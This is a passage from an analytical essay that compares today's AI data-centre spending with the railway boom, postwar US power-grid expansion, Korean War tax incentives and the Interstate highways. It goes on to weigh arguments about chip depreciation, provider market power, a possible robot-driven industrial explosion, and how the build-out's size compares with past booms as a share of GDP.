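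From company filings up to March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capital spending was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%, and projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter. The projection was correct for the five companies combined, but Alphabet and Meta reached that point well before their individual trends implied. The quarterly figures in the table come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

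| Company | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 | Year it would turn negative on Epoch AI's trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | 2026 |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | 2027 |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | 2027 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | 2028 |

A single quarter can mislead, and Alphabet's quarter includes a $5.2 billion European fine and the cost of building up an inventory of AI chips to sell. But S&P Global expects the hyperscalers as a group to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

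Even so, the five companies rely far less on borrowing than the railways did. Cash from their operations still covered 97% of their capital spending. After paying out $50.6 billion in dividends and share buybacks, they had to find about $65 billion from savings, borrowing or share sales, or 12% of what they spent on construction and equipment. The railways had borrowed more than 75%. The companies kept their share this low partly by cutting buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion, which leaves little more to cut. All five still report profits, although a data centre's cost reduces reported profit only gradually, over the life of the equipment. Meta has more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

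The reply is weakest for Oracle. S&P cut Oracle's credit rating in July to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, according to FactSet (2026). The other hyperscalers have plenty of room before a downgrade, but all of them rely to some degree on the same two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those two struggled to raise money, the hyperscalers would lose some of the revenue that justifies the build-out.

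If AI investment disappoints, the largest companies would therefore probably fare differently from the railways in 1873. Those with large advertising and software businesses can write off a bad investment and stop building, though some, such as Alphabet, have already promised to buy so much that stopping would be slow and expensive. Bankruptcies are more likely among smaller developers and AI start-ups that have no other income.

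### What would count for and against the view

If the railways are the right model, data centre spending should eventually drop steeply. The price of computing should fall as owners compete to fill half-empty sites. The most indebted companies should fail first, and their buildings and power connections should sell for much less than they cost. Construction should resume some years later.

There is little sign of empty sites so far. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% in the third quarter, Microsoft's Azure 48% and Google Cloud 103%, though Google's figure includes chips it sells to other companies. Amazon's cloud business says it has sold its capacity into 2028, according to Second Order's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Most railways in 1872 could not pay a dividend, and they had no comparable demand. But the value of these orders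 depends on whether customers can pay, and customers who fear a shortage may reserve more than they need.

Amazon expects its cloud business to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, according to Fitzgerald. If it does, and the other companies' revenue also catches up with their spending, investment could level off without a slump, which would be strong evidence against the railway comparison. The hopeful version of that comparison could also fail for a separate reason. EconoFact notes that railways made the canals of the early nineteenth century redundant, and that a newer technology could do the same to today's language models, in which case investors would lose their money and leave much less behind.

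A crash might also hit only part of the industry. Wang and Chen find signs of a bubble in AI start-ups, application companies with thin profits and speculative data centre projects, but they think real revenue supports much of the value of the largest infrastructure companies. The railway boom lasted eight years before it crashed, and the AI boom is about four years old, so another year or two without a crash would be little evidence that one isn't coming.

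## The view that the postwar expansion is the better model

Some people who expect an AI crash, such as Ben Thompson, hope it will at least leave new power stations behind. People who prefer the postwar comparison begin their argument with power stations. They point out that American electricity sales rose almost fivefold between 1950 and 1970, mostly under regulated monopolies. But they disagree about why the expansion worked, and so about what the government should copy.

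### How the power supply grew after 1945

The table's capacity figures come from the *Monthly Energy Review* (2026) and its sales figures from the *Annual Energy Review 2011*, both published by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency.

| Year | Generating capacity | Sales (billion kilowatt-hours) | Industry's share of sales | Households' share of sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
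| 1950 | 69 GW | 291 | 50% | 25% |
| 1955 | 114 GW | 497 | 52% | 26% |
| 1960 | 167 GW | 688 | 47% | 29% |
| 1965 | 235 GW | 954 | 45% | 31% |

By these figures, capacity grew 9.2% a year in the 1950s. *The Last Great Electrical Buildout and Our Future* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, gives 9.5%.

Under that system, a state commission calculated a utility's profit by multiplying the value of its plants and wires, which regulators call the rate base, by an allowed rate of return. With a rate base of $1 billion and a return of 6%, for example, the company could earn $60 million a year. If it added a $200 million power station and the commission approved, it could earn $72 million. *Governing the Grid* (2026), an essay in the political economy magazine Phenomenal World, credits this near-certain profit for the power stations and lines that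 utilities built ahead of demand.

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued that the same rule would lead a utility to choose an expensive plant over a cheaper solution. This did less harm when the job was to build a standard network on a large scale, according to the electricity newsletter Knowledge Problem's *Is Our 20th-Century Grid Up to the Current Task?*

Bigger machines made power cheaper. Early in the century Samuel Insull, who built up Chicago's electricity company, realised that a large steam turbine produced each unit of electricity for less than a small one. To keep it busy he needed many customers who used power at different hours, so he bought up other companies, as the University of Texas Energy Institute's *The History and Evolution of the U.S. Electricity Industry* describes. After the war, rising demand across the country justified larger plants, which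 cut costs, and customers bought more at the lower price. Coal and water power were also cheap. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that inflation-adjusted electricity prices fell through the 1950s. Some regions still had brownouts, because air conditioning spread faster than their planners had expected.

This way of cutting costs did not last. The economist Laurits Christensen and a colleague estimated that in 1955 nearly every power company could have lowered its unit costs by growing. By 1970 most of the country's electricity came from companies that had little more to gain from size. New plants also stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the late 1960s. If fast growth is to lower prices again, the savings will have to come from something other than bigger turbines.

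Planners also built long-distance power lines for the growth they expected, including the Pacific Intertie between the Northwest and California. According to CSIS's *Electric Demand Growth and a New Strategic Lens*, the investments of the 1950s to 1970s left enough spare capacity to absorb decades of slow growth without another expansion on that scale.

### Two explanations and two remedies

The Foundation for American Innovation calls today's growth in electricity demand "a return to normal". It cites a forecast of about 5.7% annual growth over the next five years, well below the rate of the 1950s. It thinks data centres could pay for a larger and cheaper grid if developers could get approval for plants and power lines in months instead of decades. It also wants large customers to pay for the upgrades they need, because it expects that households would otherwise subsidise badly planned AI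 campuses.

The percentages make the two periods look more alike than they are. Growth of 8–10% a year in the 1950s added only about 40 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) each year, according to Ritchie's *How unprecedented is power demand growth in the United States?* EIA data give a similar figure for that decade, but nearly 80 a year for the 1960s. Growth of 5.7% on today's production of roughly 4,400 terawatt-hours would add about 250 in a year. The economy is far larger now, so the cost may be no harder to bear, but equipment makers and construction crews still have to deliver the larger quantity.

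Phenomenal World traces the United States' ability to plan its power supply to the 1930s, when the federal government created public power bodies such as the Tennessee Valley Authority and paid for lines to farms that private companies had considered not worth serving. In its account, the country lost the ability to build ahead of demand when it introduced competition. A 1978 law made utilities buy power from independent generators, and from the late 1990s roughly half the states opened their electricity markets. After these changes, no institution had both the duty and the money to plan for growth.

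Its remedy is a National Power Authority, a government corporation that would plan and build long-distance lines and finance nuclear, geothermal and battery projects. The authority would borrow through Treasury-backed bonds at around 5%, compared with the return of about 9.7% that regulators allow utility shareholders. The proposal's recent model is Texas, where in 2005 the legislature told the state's utility commission to choose windy regions and connect them to the cities, at a cost of about $7 billion. Wind capacity grew from under 5 GW to nearly 22 GW by 2018, and the grid operator estimated that customers would save $2 billion a year.

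The saving from public borrowing is smaller than those two rates suggest. The 9.7% applies only to the money shareholders put in, and utilities borrow much of the rest at lower rates. Treasury borrowing is also cheap partly because taxpayers carry the risk of a bad project. Phenomenal World itself describes the postwar system as a compromise that fell far short of the New Deal's ambitions. The fastest growth came when private companies with a nearly guaranteed profit did much of the building, so the postwar record supports the essay's point about guaranteed returns better than its case for a national builder.

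Faster permits would not bring back that guarantee, though they would help developers that have already decided to build. Private developers organise and fund 88% of the large American power projects now in development, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*. An independent developer has no captive customers and no allowed return. If it builds too early, the extra supply pushes down the price of power and the developer takes the loss, so it has good reason to wait until demand is certain.

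### State goals and private owners in the Korean War

Both essays leave out a federal programme that encouraged the expansion in the early 1950s. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Congress passed the Defense Production Act, and the government began setting production goals for private industry. In a message to Congress in April 1951, kept by the Truman Library (1951), President Truman listed some of them:

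- Steel capacity would rise from 100 million to at least 117 million tons a year within two years.
- Aluminium capacity would rise from 750,000 to 1.3 million tons a year by 1953.
- Electricity companies would add at least 22 GW to the existing 67.5 GW in three years.

The government lent money to manufacturers, guaranteed other loans and directed scarce metals to essential uses. In January 1951 it froze most prices and wages. By May, 344 of the 440 reserve plants left from the Second World War were back in production or about to be, according to Time's *Mobilization*. But unlike Roosevelt, Truman had no general power to build new defence plants, and he asked Congress for it. Until Congress granted it, he said, private businessmen had the final decision.

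He persuaded them mainly with a tax break. Normally a company deducts the cost of a plant from its taxable profit over the plant's life. Under the programme, a company whose project fitted an open goal could apply for a "certificate of necessity", which let it deduct part of the cost over five years. On a $1,000 project the government might certify $600 and leave the other $400 on the normal schedule. The company paid less tax in the first five years and more later, which was in effect an interest-free loan.

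Officials issued almost 22,000 certificates between November 1950 and March 1957, according to the Senate Finance Committee hearing record *Rapid Amortization of Emergency Facilities* (1957). The projects cost almost $39 billion, of which nearly $23 billion qualified for rapid amortization. By the end of 1955, metal producers had received about 20% of the certified total, railways over 16% and utilities over 14%.

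In March 1952 officials set a goal of adding 32 GW of generating capacity to the 75 GW that existed at the end of 1951. They later raised the target to a total of 150 GW by the end of 1958, and the EIA's figures for 1955 and 1960 suggest that the country came close. Capacity grew about 10.5% a year in the first half of the decade and 7.9% in the second, which fits the idea that the programme sped up construction. But the country had started the decade short of power, and utilities would have built quickly even without a tax break.

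Senators pressed that objection in the hearing. Harry Byrd, the committee's chairman, saw no reason to give a tax break to utilities, whose profits regulators already guaranteed. He cited Idaho Power, which had received a $65 million write-off for two dams six months after it began building them. Gordon Gray, who ran the programme, conceded that he did not think the company had claimed to need the money. He had approved the write-off largely out of fairness, since more than 900 similar power projects had already qualified. Treasury Secretary George Humphrey put the interest cost of the whole programme at about $3 billion and called the programme "an artificial stimulus of a dangerous type".

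In July 2025, Congress restored a broader tax break through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which lets companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment, including AI servers, in its first year of use. Officials set no goals and issue no certificates, so the law avoids the favouritism between industries that Humphrey disliked, but it also gives the government no say over what companies build. It generally excludes equipment owned by regulated utilities, which the 1950s programme helped.

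The two tax breaks also differ in value, because the Korean War one gave its largest reward to long-lived plants, while the new one matters much less for the chips that dominate AI spending. Suppose interest is 5% and a company deducts the cost of a plant in equal yearly parts. A dollar deducted over 30 years, a plausible life for a power station, is worth about 51 cents today, and a dollar deducted over five years is worth about 87 cents. At the 52% corporate tax rate of the 1950s, the five-year schedule saved the owner about 18 cents on each certified dollar. Tax rules already spread the cost of a server over about five years. Deducting it all at the end of the first year raises the value of each dollar deducted from 87 cents to 95, which saves less than 2 cents at today's 21% rate. That comes to about $500 million on the $28 billion of computing equipment in a gigawatt of data centre.

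### How drivers paid for the Interstates

Senator Byrd had already shaped another part of the postwar expansion, the Interstate highways. In 1955 a committee under General Lucius Clay proposed that a new federal corporation borrow $20 billion over 30 years to build them. Byrd replied that the interest would add $11.5 billion, and that moving the debt to a corporation did not eliminate it. This history comes from Weingroff's *Senator Harry Flood Byrd of Virginia* (2017).

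Congress rejected the bonds and in 1956 created the Highway Trust Fund, financed by taxes on road users. The tax on petrol and diesel rose from 2 to 3 cents a gallon and the tax on tyres from 5 to 8 cents a pound, and owners of heavy vehicles paid a new yearly charge. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate Frequently Asked Questions*, the federal government paid 90% of the cost, while the states paid the rest, built the roads and owned them.

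An amendment by Byrd required the government to cut payments to the states if the fund would otherwise run short. In July 1959, with the fund facing insolvency in the 1960 budget year, the Eisenhower administration warned states that they would get no new money for Interstate contracts, as the Eno Center for Transportation's *The First Time the Highway Trust Fund Went Broke* recounts. Congress had relied on a cost estimate of $27 billion in 1956, but by the Federal Highway Administration's later counts the total was $37.6 billion in 1958 and $128.9 billion in 1991. Inflation, extra miles and stricter standards all contributed to the increase. Paying for the roads from current taxes avoided adding to the national debt, but construction could go no faster than the money came in.

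Phenomenal World proposes copying this arrangement with a Grid Trust Fund, paid for partly by general revenue and partly by a federal tax of 1.5 cents on each kilowatt-hour that data centres use. It expects the tax to raise nearly $100 billion in ten years. To raise that much, data centres would have to use an average of about 650 terawatt-hours a year, more than twice what they used in 2025. Millions of drivers paid into the highway fund, but most of the grid fund's tax revenue would come from one industry, and its income would fall if demand for AI fell.

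### What changes when a few large customers drive demand

Households never bought most of the electricity in the postwar period. In 1950 they bought a quarter and industry bought half. Some of the new industrial customers were very large for their time. The government's power plan allowed 1.9 GW for the atomic energy programme and 1.5 GW for aluminium, together about a tenth of the 32 GW the government first asked for. But data centres differ from these customers in ways that make the postwar system harder to copy.

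An aluminium smelter could be a flexible customer. On 27 January 1957 the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal supplier in the Northwest, cut about 490 megawatts of supply to industrial customers whose contracts allowed interruptions, stopping seven aluminium production lines. Data centre owners expect very reliable power, so the grid needs more spare capacity to serve them unless they agree to similar contracts.

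Factories also brought jobs and tax revenue, so households put up with utilities charging them more than large industrial customers. Phenomenal World argues that data centres still get the lower prices but employ few people once construction ends. A company choosing a site can also bargain for a low rate by threatening to go to another state.

The larger risk is that demand disappears or never arrives after the utility has built for it. A 1 GW campus running continuously uses about as much electricity as 850,000 average households, but a single company can close the campus or never finish it, whereas families move out one at a time and others replace them. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, while a utility recovers the cost of a power station over several decades. Knowledge Problem points out that the old model assumed fairly predictable demand, but the forecasts that Phenomenal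 World cites for growth in peak demand by 2030 run from 103 to 197 GW, a gap larger than the country's entire generating capacity in 1950.

Fast, broad growth in electricity demand once corrected planning mistakes. With demand rising 9% a year, a utility that had built 20% too much would fill the surplus in about two years. At 1% a year, the average since 2000, it would take about 18, and customers would pay for the idle plant in the meantime. Utilities learned this after 1973, when growth slowed and they cancelled many plants. If data centres account for most of the new demand, a surplus would appear just when their growth had stopped.

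Regulators can protect other customers by making data centres pay a separate, higher rate or supply their own power. Both essays argue that large users should cover more of their own costs, though Phenomenal World argues that state commissions probably can't resist companies with so much money and so many possible sites. It favours the federal tax because no state could undercut it. The tax would also spread the risk of one campus closing, since the others would keep paying, but it would protect much less against a fall in demand across the whole industry.

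The new customers can better afford to commit themselves than the old ones could. Power makes up only 5–8% of the cost of a data centre, by Phenomenal World's figures, and delay costs the owners a great deal. A utility could therefore ask for a contract that lasts as long as the loan on the new plant, with a minimum payment even if the campus stands empty. That contract would protect the utility only if the company that signed it could pay. Many developers sign through a separate legal entity created for the project, so a regulator would also need a guarantee from the parent company.

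## The view that no past episode is a good guide

People built the railways, war plants and postwar power stations, and much of what they built stayed useful for decades. Those who reject every past comparison think AI will be different, for two separate reasons. Some think the build-out will leave behind much less of lasting use than earlier ones did. Others think AI could eventually do the construction itself, which could make growth much faster than ever before.

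### Short-lived equipment

Paul Kedrosky, an investor and research fellow at MIT, wrote in July 2025 that AI data centres "are not railroads" (quoted in Willison 2025). He described them as short-lived facilities whose owners must keep replacing the hardware to protect their profits, because the cost of computing keeps falling.

Kedrosky gave a second reason that December, in an interview published by the economist Paul Krugman, *Talking With Paul Kedrosky* (Krugman, 2025). He compared a data centre to a warehouse full of bananas, because its contents spoil quickly. He said that companies that train models run their chips at full capacity day and night, and the heat damages them, so many fail within two or three years, before a better chip would have replaced them.

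The industry usually replies that the lasting asset is the "powered shell", the building with its electricity and cooling, into which an owner can put new chips. Kedrosky answers that the chips are most of the cost, so an owner who got the shell for free would still have most of the cost to pay. But the shell comes with a grid connection, often the hardest part of a data centre to obtain. Kedrosky's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that a crash would leave cheap computing, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would leave something useful.

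The rate at which chips lose value is disputed. Kshirsagar (2025), in *AI Chip Lifespans*, argues that old chips find buyers, but at prices too low to justify the five- or six-year lifespans that companies assume in their accounts. Fortune (2025), however, reports a research firm's view that fears of rapid depreciation are overstated.

### Who keeps the gains

Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs the technology policy clinic at Princeton, argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that in past booms investors lost money but society gained, because the owners could not capture most of what their customers earned from the new infrastructure. Railways, for example, captured 7% of the gains they created, by Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimate. Kshirsagar names three constraints on the owners and thinks AI companies escape all of them.

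Owners of earlier infrastructure were constrained partly by how they charged. Railways charged by weight and distance, so a farmer who switched to a more valuable crop kept the extra profit. Electricity companies charged by the kilowatt-hour, and telecoms companies by the month or the gigabyte. Regulators eventually stopped railways and electricity companies from charging much more than their costs. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. A customer's bill therefore grows as its product succeeds, and no regulator caps the rate.

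This is the weakest of Kshirsagar's three points. Freight bills also grew with tonnage, and he accepts that AI companies charge every customer the same published rate per token. That leaves the lack of regulation as the main difference between AI companies and the railways. But by his own account the railway law of 1887 had little effect for nearly two decades, and Hornbeck and Rotemberg's 7% is for 1890, so something other than price regulation must have restrained the railways. It may have been competition between lines, which could restrain AI companies too.

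Past owners also knew little about their customers' businesses. A railway knew how much grain a district shipped but not which farms made money, and an electricity company knew how much power a factory used but not which of its processes were most valuable. An AI provider can see how often customers call its models and what kinds of question they send, so it can tell which new products are doing well. Kshirsagar says this could help a provider pick out good ideas and compete with the customers who had them. He gives no case of a provider doing this, though, and large customers can try to forbid it in their contracts.

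The last constraint was that owners found it hard to enter their customers' business. Railways did not know how to farm, and regulators blocked those that tried to expand in that direction. Some telecoms companies tried to compete with internet start-ups in the 1990s and failed. Microsoft and Google, by contrast, already sell office software while selling AI models to companies that make rival software. Netflix rented servers from Amazon but wrote the software that made its service valuable, whereas a company that builds on a language model also rents much of the capability that makes its product valuable. Kshirsagar's argument is strongest on this constraint, because the hyperscalers are already in their customers' markets.

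He thinks that if the hyperscalers can take a large enough share of their customers' gains, their revenue may cover what they have spent and there may be no crash, but the benefits will reach fewer people. If a crash comes anyway, he expects, like Thompson, that old chips won't help newcomers as cheap fibre did, and that only companies with large and steady free cash flow will survive. He names Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. Three of those four had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, though they could make it positive again by building less.

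Kshirsagar makes an exception for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can run a copy. Customers who can switch to one don't have to accept a provider's price or let the provider see their data. Weights also don't wear out, so new companies could still use them after a crash. He wants governments to help with public computing and rules that make switching providers easier.

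Kedrosky considers what the same models mean for investors. He expects small, cheap ones, such as those from the Chinese company Moonshot, to take work from the large data centres. If both men are right, open models protect the public partly by cutting the revenue that the hyperscalers need. But running them still takes chips, and by Epoch AI's count the five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power.

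### Machines that build more machines

The other argument against past comparisons concerns labour. Wartime and postwar builders could order more steel but could not manufacture more workers. If AI and robots could do all the work, an economy could manufacture its own workforce, and each round of factories could build the next.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how this might happen in three stages. They call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

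- **AI directs human workers.** People wear cameras and microphones, and AI tells them how to work better and reorganises their factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a gain of about two times from better workers, three times from better-run firms and two times from office workers moving to manual jobs. Together that makes roughly a tenfold rise in physical output, which can happen only once.
- **Robots replace them.** Robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more robots. At first their number doubles in about a year, compared with six years for the world's most recent doubling. As factories gain experience the robots get cheaper, so later doublings take less time.
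- **Machines become very small.** Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as a limit.

They estimate the one-year figure in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturing, which adds value each year equal to about half of its physical capital and so would need about two years to reproduce that capital. They expect AI management to cut that time by a factor of two to four. The second method, which they trust less, compares the cost of a robot with the value of its work. A $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. They raise this estimate to one or two years to allow for building new factories, then lower it to about one year to account for cheap AI planning.

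The last stage has much less support. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls comparisons with fruit flies weak evidence because nobody knows whether they apply to machines.

### How fast a fully automated economy could grow

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, gave the middle stage stronger support in a 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He used data on factories and equipment and the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to calculate the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

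A made-up economy with one product shows the method. Suppose it needs $80 of machines to make $100 of new machines a year, and uses $45 of that output as materials and $5 to replace worn-out machines. Adding the remaining $50 to the original $80 is growth of about 62% a year, which doubles the economy in a little over a year.

Binder does this for 398 industries at once and looks for the mix of output that lets all of them grow at the same rate. He solves x = Ax + Dx + gKx for the largest possible growth rate g. Here x lists the output of each industry, and A, D and K give the materials, replacements and capital that each dollar of output requires.

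He first assumes that AI and robots can replace every worker, with no other new technology. He then adds costs and delays one at a time. In the last column, plants run around the clock as in a wartime emergency, with normal stops for maintenance.

| Assumption added at each step | Doubling time, plants run as today | Doubling time, plants run day and night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
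| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining gets harder and clean power replaces fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| New equipment takes a month to start work and new buildings six | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that an AI needs about as much computing as a human brain. Plausible estimates of the brain's computing differ by a factor of 10,000. If both the robot body and the computing were ten times as expensive, the day-and-night figure in the second row would rise only to 1.5 years. These two uncertain numbers matter less than they seem because most of the economy's capital is in ordinary factories, buildings and machinery.

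These rates apply to an economy already arranged for growth, but today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services. Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that electricity generation would double about four years after full automation and again two years later. In the 1950s, the fastest decade of the postwar expansion, American electricity sales took about eight years to double.

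The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows production methods to change, but only to ones that exist now or existed in the past. The doubling time falls to between four and eight months. Some of that gain comes from returning to older methods. A steel mill in 1947 used more workers and less machinery per ton of steel than a modern one, so if robots make labour cheap, the old method costs less.

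### Objections to the growth calculations

Economists commonly object that a few tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, will resist automation and hold back the rest. In their model of past growth, freezing the set of automated tasks sharply slows productivity growth, however fast the machines improve. Binder replies that workers freed from other tasks can move to the ones that remain, so if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold without more workers. This holds if people can switch jobs easily, but it would fail if the last task needed a rare skill, such as specialised electrical work, where OpenAI already expects a shortage of workers.

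A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that advanced chip-making, a complex industry with long delays, might be the bottleneck. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital required, but said he had not studied them in detail. He also leaves out foreign trade, so an American boom could be held up by chip plants in Taiwan, which his model treats as domestic.

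A more general objection concerns diminishing returns. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that in models where capital reproduces itself, growth eventually slows if each addition of capital is even slightly less productive than the last. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) allows for the same possibility in a model of robot populations. In one of its four scenarios, robots sustain their numbers without human help, but the population levels off.

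Energy is the most likely cause of such a slowdown. Binder finds that oil would run short after a few doublings. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* noted that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used to make it, which limits how fast a solar-powered factory could copy itself. Epoch AI cites a later design by Binder for a much simpler solar power system that could double within weeks, but nobody has built one.

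Society might also choose to consume more and reinvest less. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and a Forethought researcher conceded that reinvesting only a fifth would make the doublings five times slower. Binder thinks rivalry would push companies and countries to save much more. He adds that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take over ten times today's output, so demand would not run out soon.

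Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, since Binder's result depends mostly on assuming full automation, and he wrote in August 2026 that current AI systems are not close to it.

### What each argument predicts

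If Kedrosky and Kshirsagar are right, a fall in AI spending would push down the price of old chips without producing a wave of new companies to use them, and the hyperscalers would own a larger share of the industry afterwards. If spending does not fall, the hyperscalers can be expected to take a growing share of what their customers earn and launch more products that compete with those customers.

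An industrial explosion would show up first outside the data centres. Investors would bid up the price of machine tools and construction, and robot production would double every year or so. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, think factories could make 5–15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand jumped. Fewer than 100,000 had been made in total by 2025. Until something like that happens, people will build the data centres and wait years for some equipment, so past construction rates remain a reasonable guide, though companies today may build more slowly than wartime factories did.

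Kedrosky does not expect any of this. He said in December 2025 that language models were close to a dead end outside software and would not lead to AGI. That argument has since weakened, given the original AI proofs of long-standing open problems in mathematics that Binder points to.

A reader could accept both arguments, because Kshirsagar's is about who owns the machines and Binder's is about how fast they multiply. Binder also expects automation to concentrate power. A government that no longer needs its citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers would have less reason to listen to them, much as some oil states ignore their people now.

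Fast growth would also greatly weaken Kedrosky's objection, because short-lived equipment is a serious drawback mainly if growth stays slow. If the economy doubled every year, a machine built to last thirty years would be a negligible part of it for nearly all the machine's life, so Binder finds that builders would do better with cheap equipment that wears out sooner. By the time a chip that lasted three years needed replacing, the economy would be eight times as large.

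The order of events matters too. If AI spending collapsed in 2028 and full automation arrived in 2035, most of the chips bought this year would be out of use by then. The owners of power connections and chip plants would start with an advantage, but investors in 2028 would still have lost their money.

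## How large the build-out is relative to the economy

Van Nieuwerburgh expects the AI build-out to take a larger share of the American economy than canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecoms did in their time. Other rankings put it far below the railways. Much of the disagreement arises because some people average spending over many years, some use the highest year and some add up a whole programme. The rest is about what to include, such as the chips in a data centre, which make it cost about three times as much, or the trains on a railway.

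### Averages, peaks and totals

Suppose a country spends 1% of GDP on canals in one year, 4% in the next and 1% in the third. It spends 2% a year on average, 4% at the peak and 6% of a year's GDP in total. All three figures are correct, but comparing one programme's average with another's peak can easily give the wrong ranking.

The table gives published averages and totals. The averages come from the March draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, and the totals come from Moorhouse, who interviewed Binder about fast growth.

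| Episode | Average per year | Peak year | Total, as a share of one year's GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Railways | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 6.0% (1870) | 207% (71 years) |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | – | – |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | 2.0% (1964) | 9% (37 years) |
| Telecoms | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.2% (2000) | – |
| Second World War | – | 37.8% (1944) | – |

Dividing each total by its number of years makes it comparable with the averages. For the railways, 207% over 71 years is about 2.9% a year, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's 2.4%. For the Interstates, 9% over 37 years is 0.24% a year, about a seventh of his 1.6%. The choice of years can't explain that gap, because even if the government had spent the whole 9% in Van Nieuwerburgh's eighteen years, the average would be 0.5%.

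Moorhouse and Van Nieuwerburgh seem to have counted different roads. The Federal Highway Administration's final count for the Interstates, $128.9 billion, is about 9% of GDP in 1973, near the middle of the programme, so Moorhouse's total appears to cover the Interstates alone. American GDP from 1956 to 1973 added up to about $14 trillion, and Van Nieuwerburgh's 1.6% of that is roughly $230 billion, more than the Interstates cost in their whole history. His figure therefore probably covers all the road building of the period, including ordinary state and local roads. The 2.0% peak is also too high for the Interstates alone, since it would mean about $14 billion in 1964.

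Estimates for the railways agree much better. A forum commenter, tripletao, quotes a College of William & Mary working paper that puts railway investment at 2.49% of GDP in the 1830s, 2.51% in the 1840s and 2.93% in the 1850s. The commenter was looking for the source of a claim that railway spending peaked at about 20% of GDP, but the paper contains no figure close to that.

Averages also depend on the period they cover. Van Nieuwerburgh averages AI over eight years of expected boom but the railways over 25 years, which include the slump after 1873, when track-laying fell by almost four-fifths. A short boom should be compared with the short period when railway spending was highest. The William & Mary paper gives 4.31% for 1848–1854, which is higher than his forecast for AI, but this is weak evidence because the paper doesn't make clear whether the figure includes spending from earlier years.

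Van Nieuwerburgh has since revised some of his figures for past booms. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) gives the September version, with railways at 2.24% of GDP for 1870–1890 and telecoms at 1.10% for 1996–2003. The telecoms figure rose by more than a third, although it covers the same years. In an October interview, he said that he had compiled the figures for past booms on different bases, and that the railway figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives, carriages and wagons.

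That omission makes AI look larger by comparison, because his AI figure includes the chips. Buildings and power connections make up about $13 billion of the $41 billion that a gigawatt of data centre costs. If AI investment averages 3.63% of GDP, as he forecast in September, buildings and power connections would average about 1.2%, roughly half of the railways' 2.24%. AI can therefore rank above or below the railways depending on whether equipment is counted. The highway figure also leaves out cars and lorries.

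Some published comparisons also mix the three kinds of figure. Columbia Business School, where Van Nieuwerburgh teaches, summarised his March forecast of 2.8% for AI as "larger than the railroad boom at its peak". The forecast was larger than the railways' average, but less than half of their 6.0% peak. Berg and Ho put the Manhattan Project's peak year at 0.4% of GDP, but some peak-year rankings list it at 0.9%, which is the project's total cost of about $2 billion as a share of 1945 GDP.

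The wartime peak of 37.8% of the economy covers everything the armed forces bought, including soldiers' pay, food and ammunition. War plants, the part most like data centres, accounted for only a small share of this spending, so the figure is better evidence of how much of its output a country can redirect in an emergency. The same share of today's economy would be about $12 trillion a year, about fifteen times what the hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026.

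### Why the forecast rose from 2.8% to 3.63%

Van Nieuwerburgh's figure for AI, an average of about 2.8% of GDP a year, is a forecast he made in March. He started from announced and planned projects, which could add up to 200 GW of American data centres between 2026 and 2032. At $41 billion a gigawatt, they would cost $8.2 trillion. He spread that cost over eight years and assumed that GDP would grow 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. Spreading it over the seven years from 2026 to 2032 would have given about 3.1%.

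In September he cut his forecast of the capacity companies will finish by 2032 from 200 GW to 183 GW and kept the cost at $41 billion per gigawatt. But he added the money they will have spent by then on another 118 GW that they will finish later. The 183 GW cost about $7.5 trillion, which leaves about $2.8 trillion of his new $10.3 trillion total for the unfinished campuses, or 58% of their eventual cost. The forecast therefore rose because he counted construction in progress, not because he expected faster building or more expensive chips.

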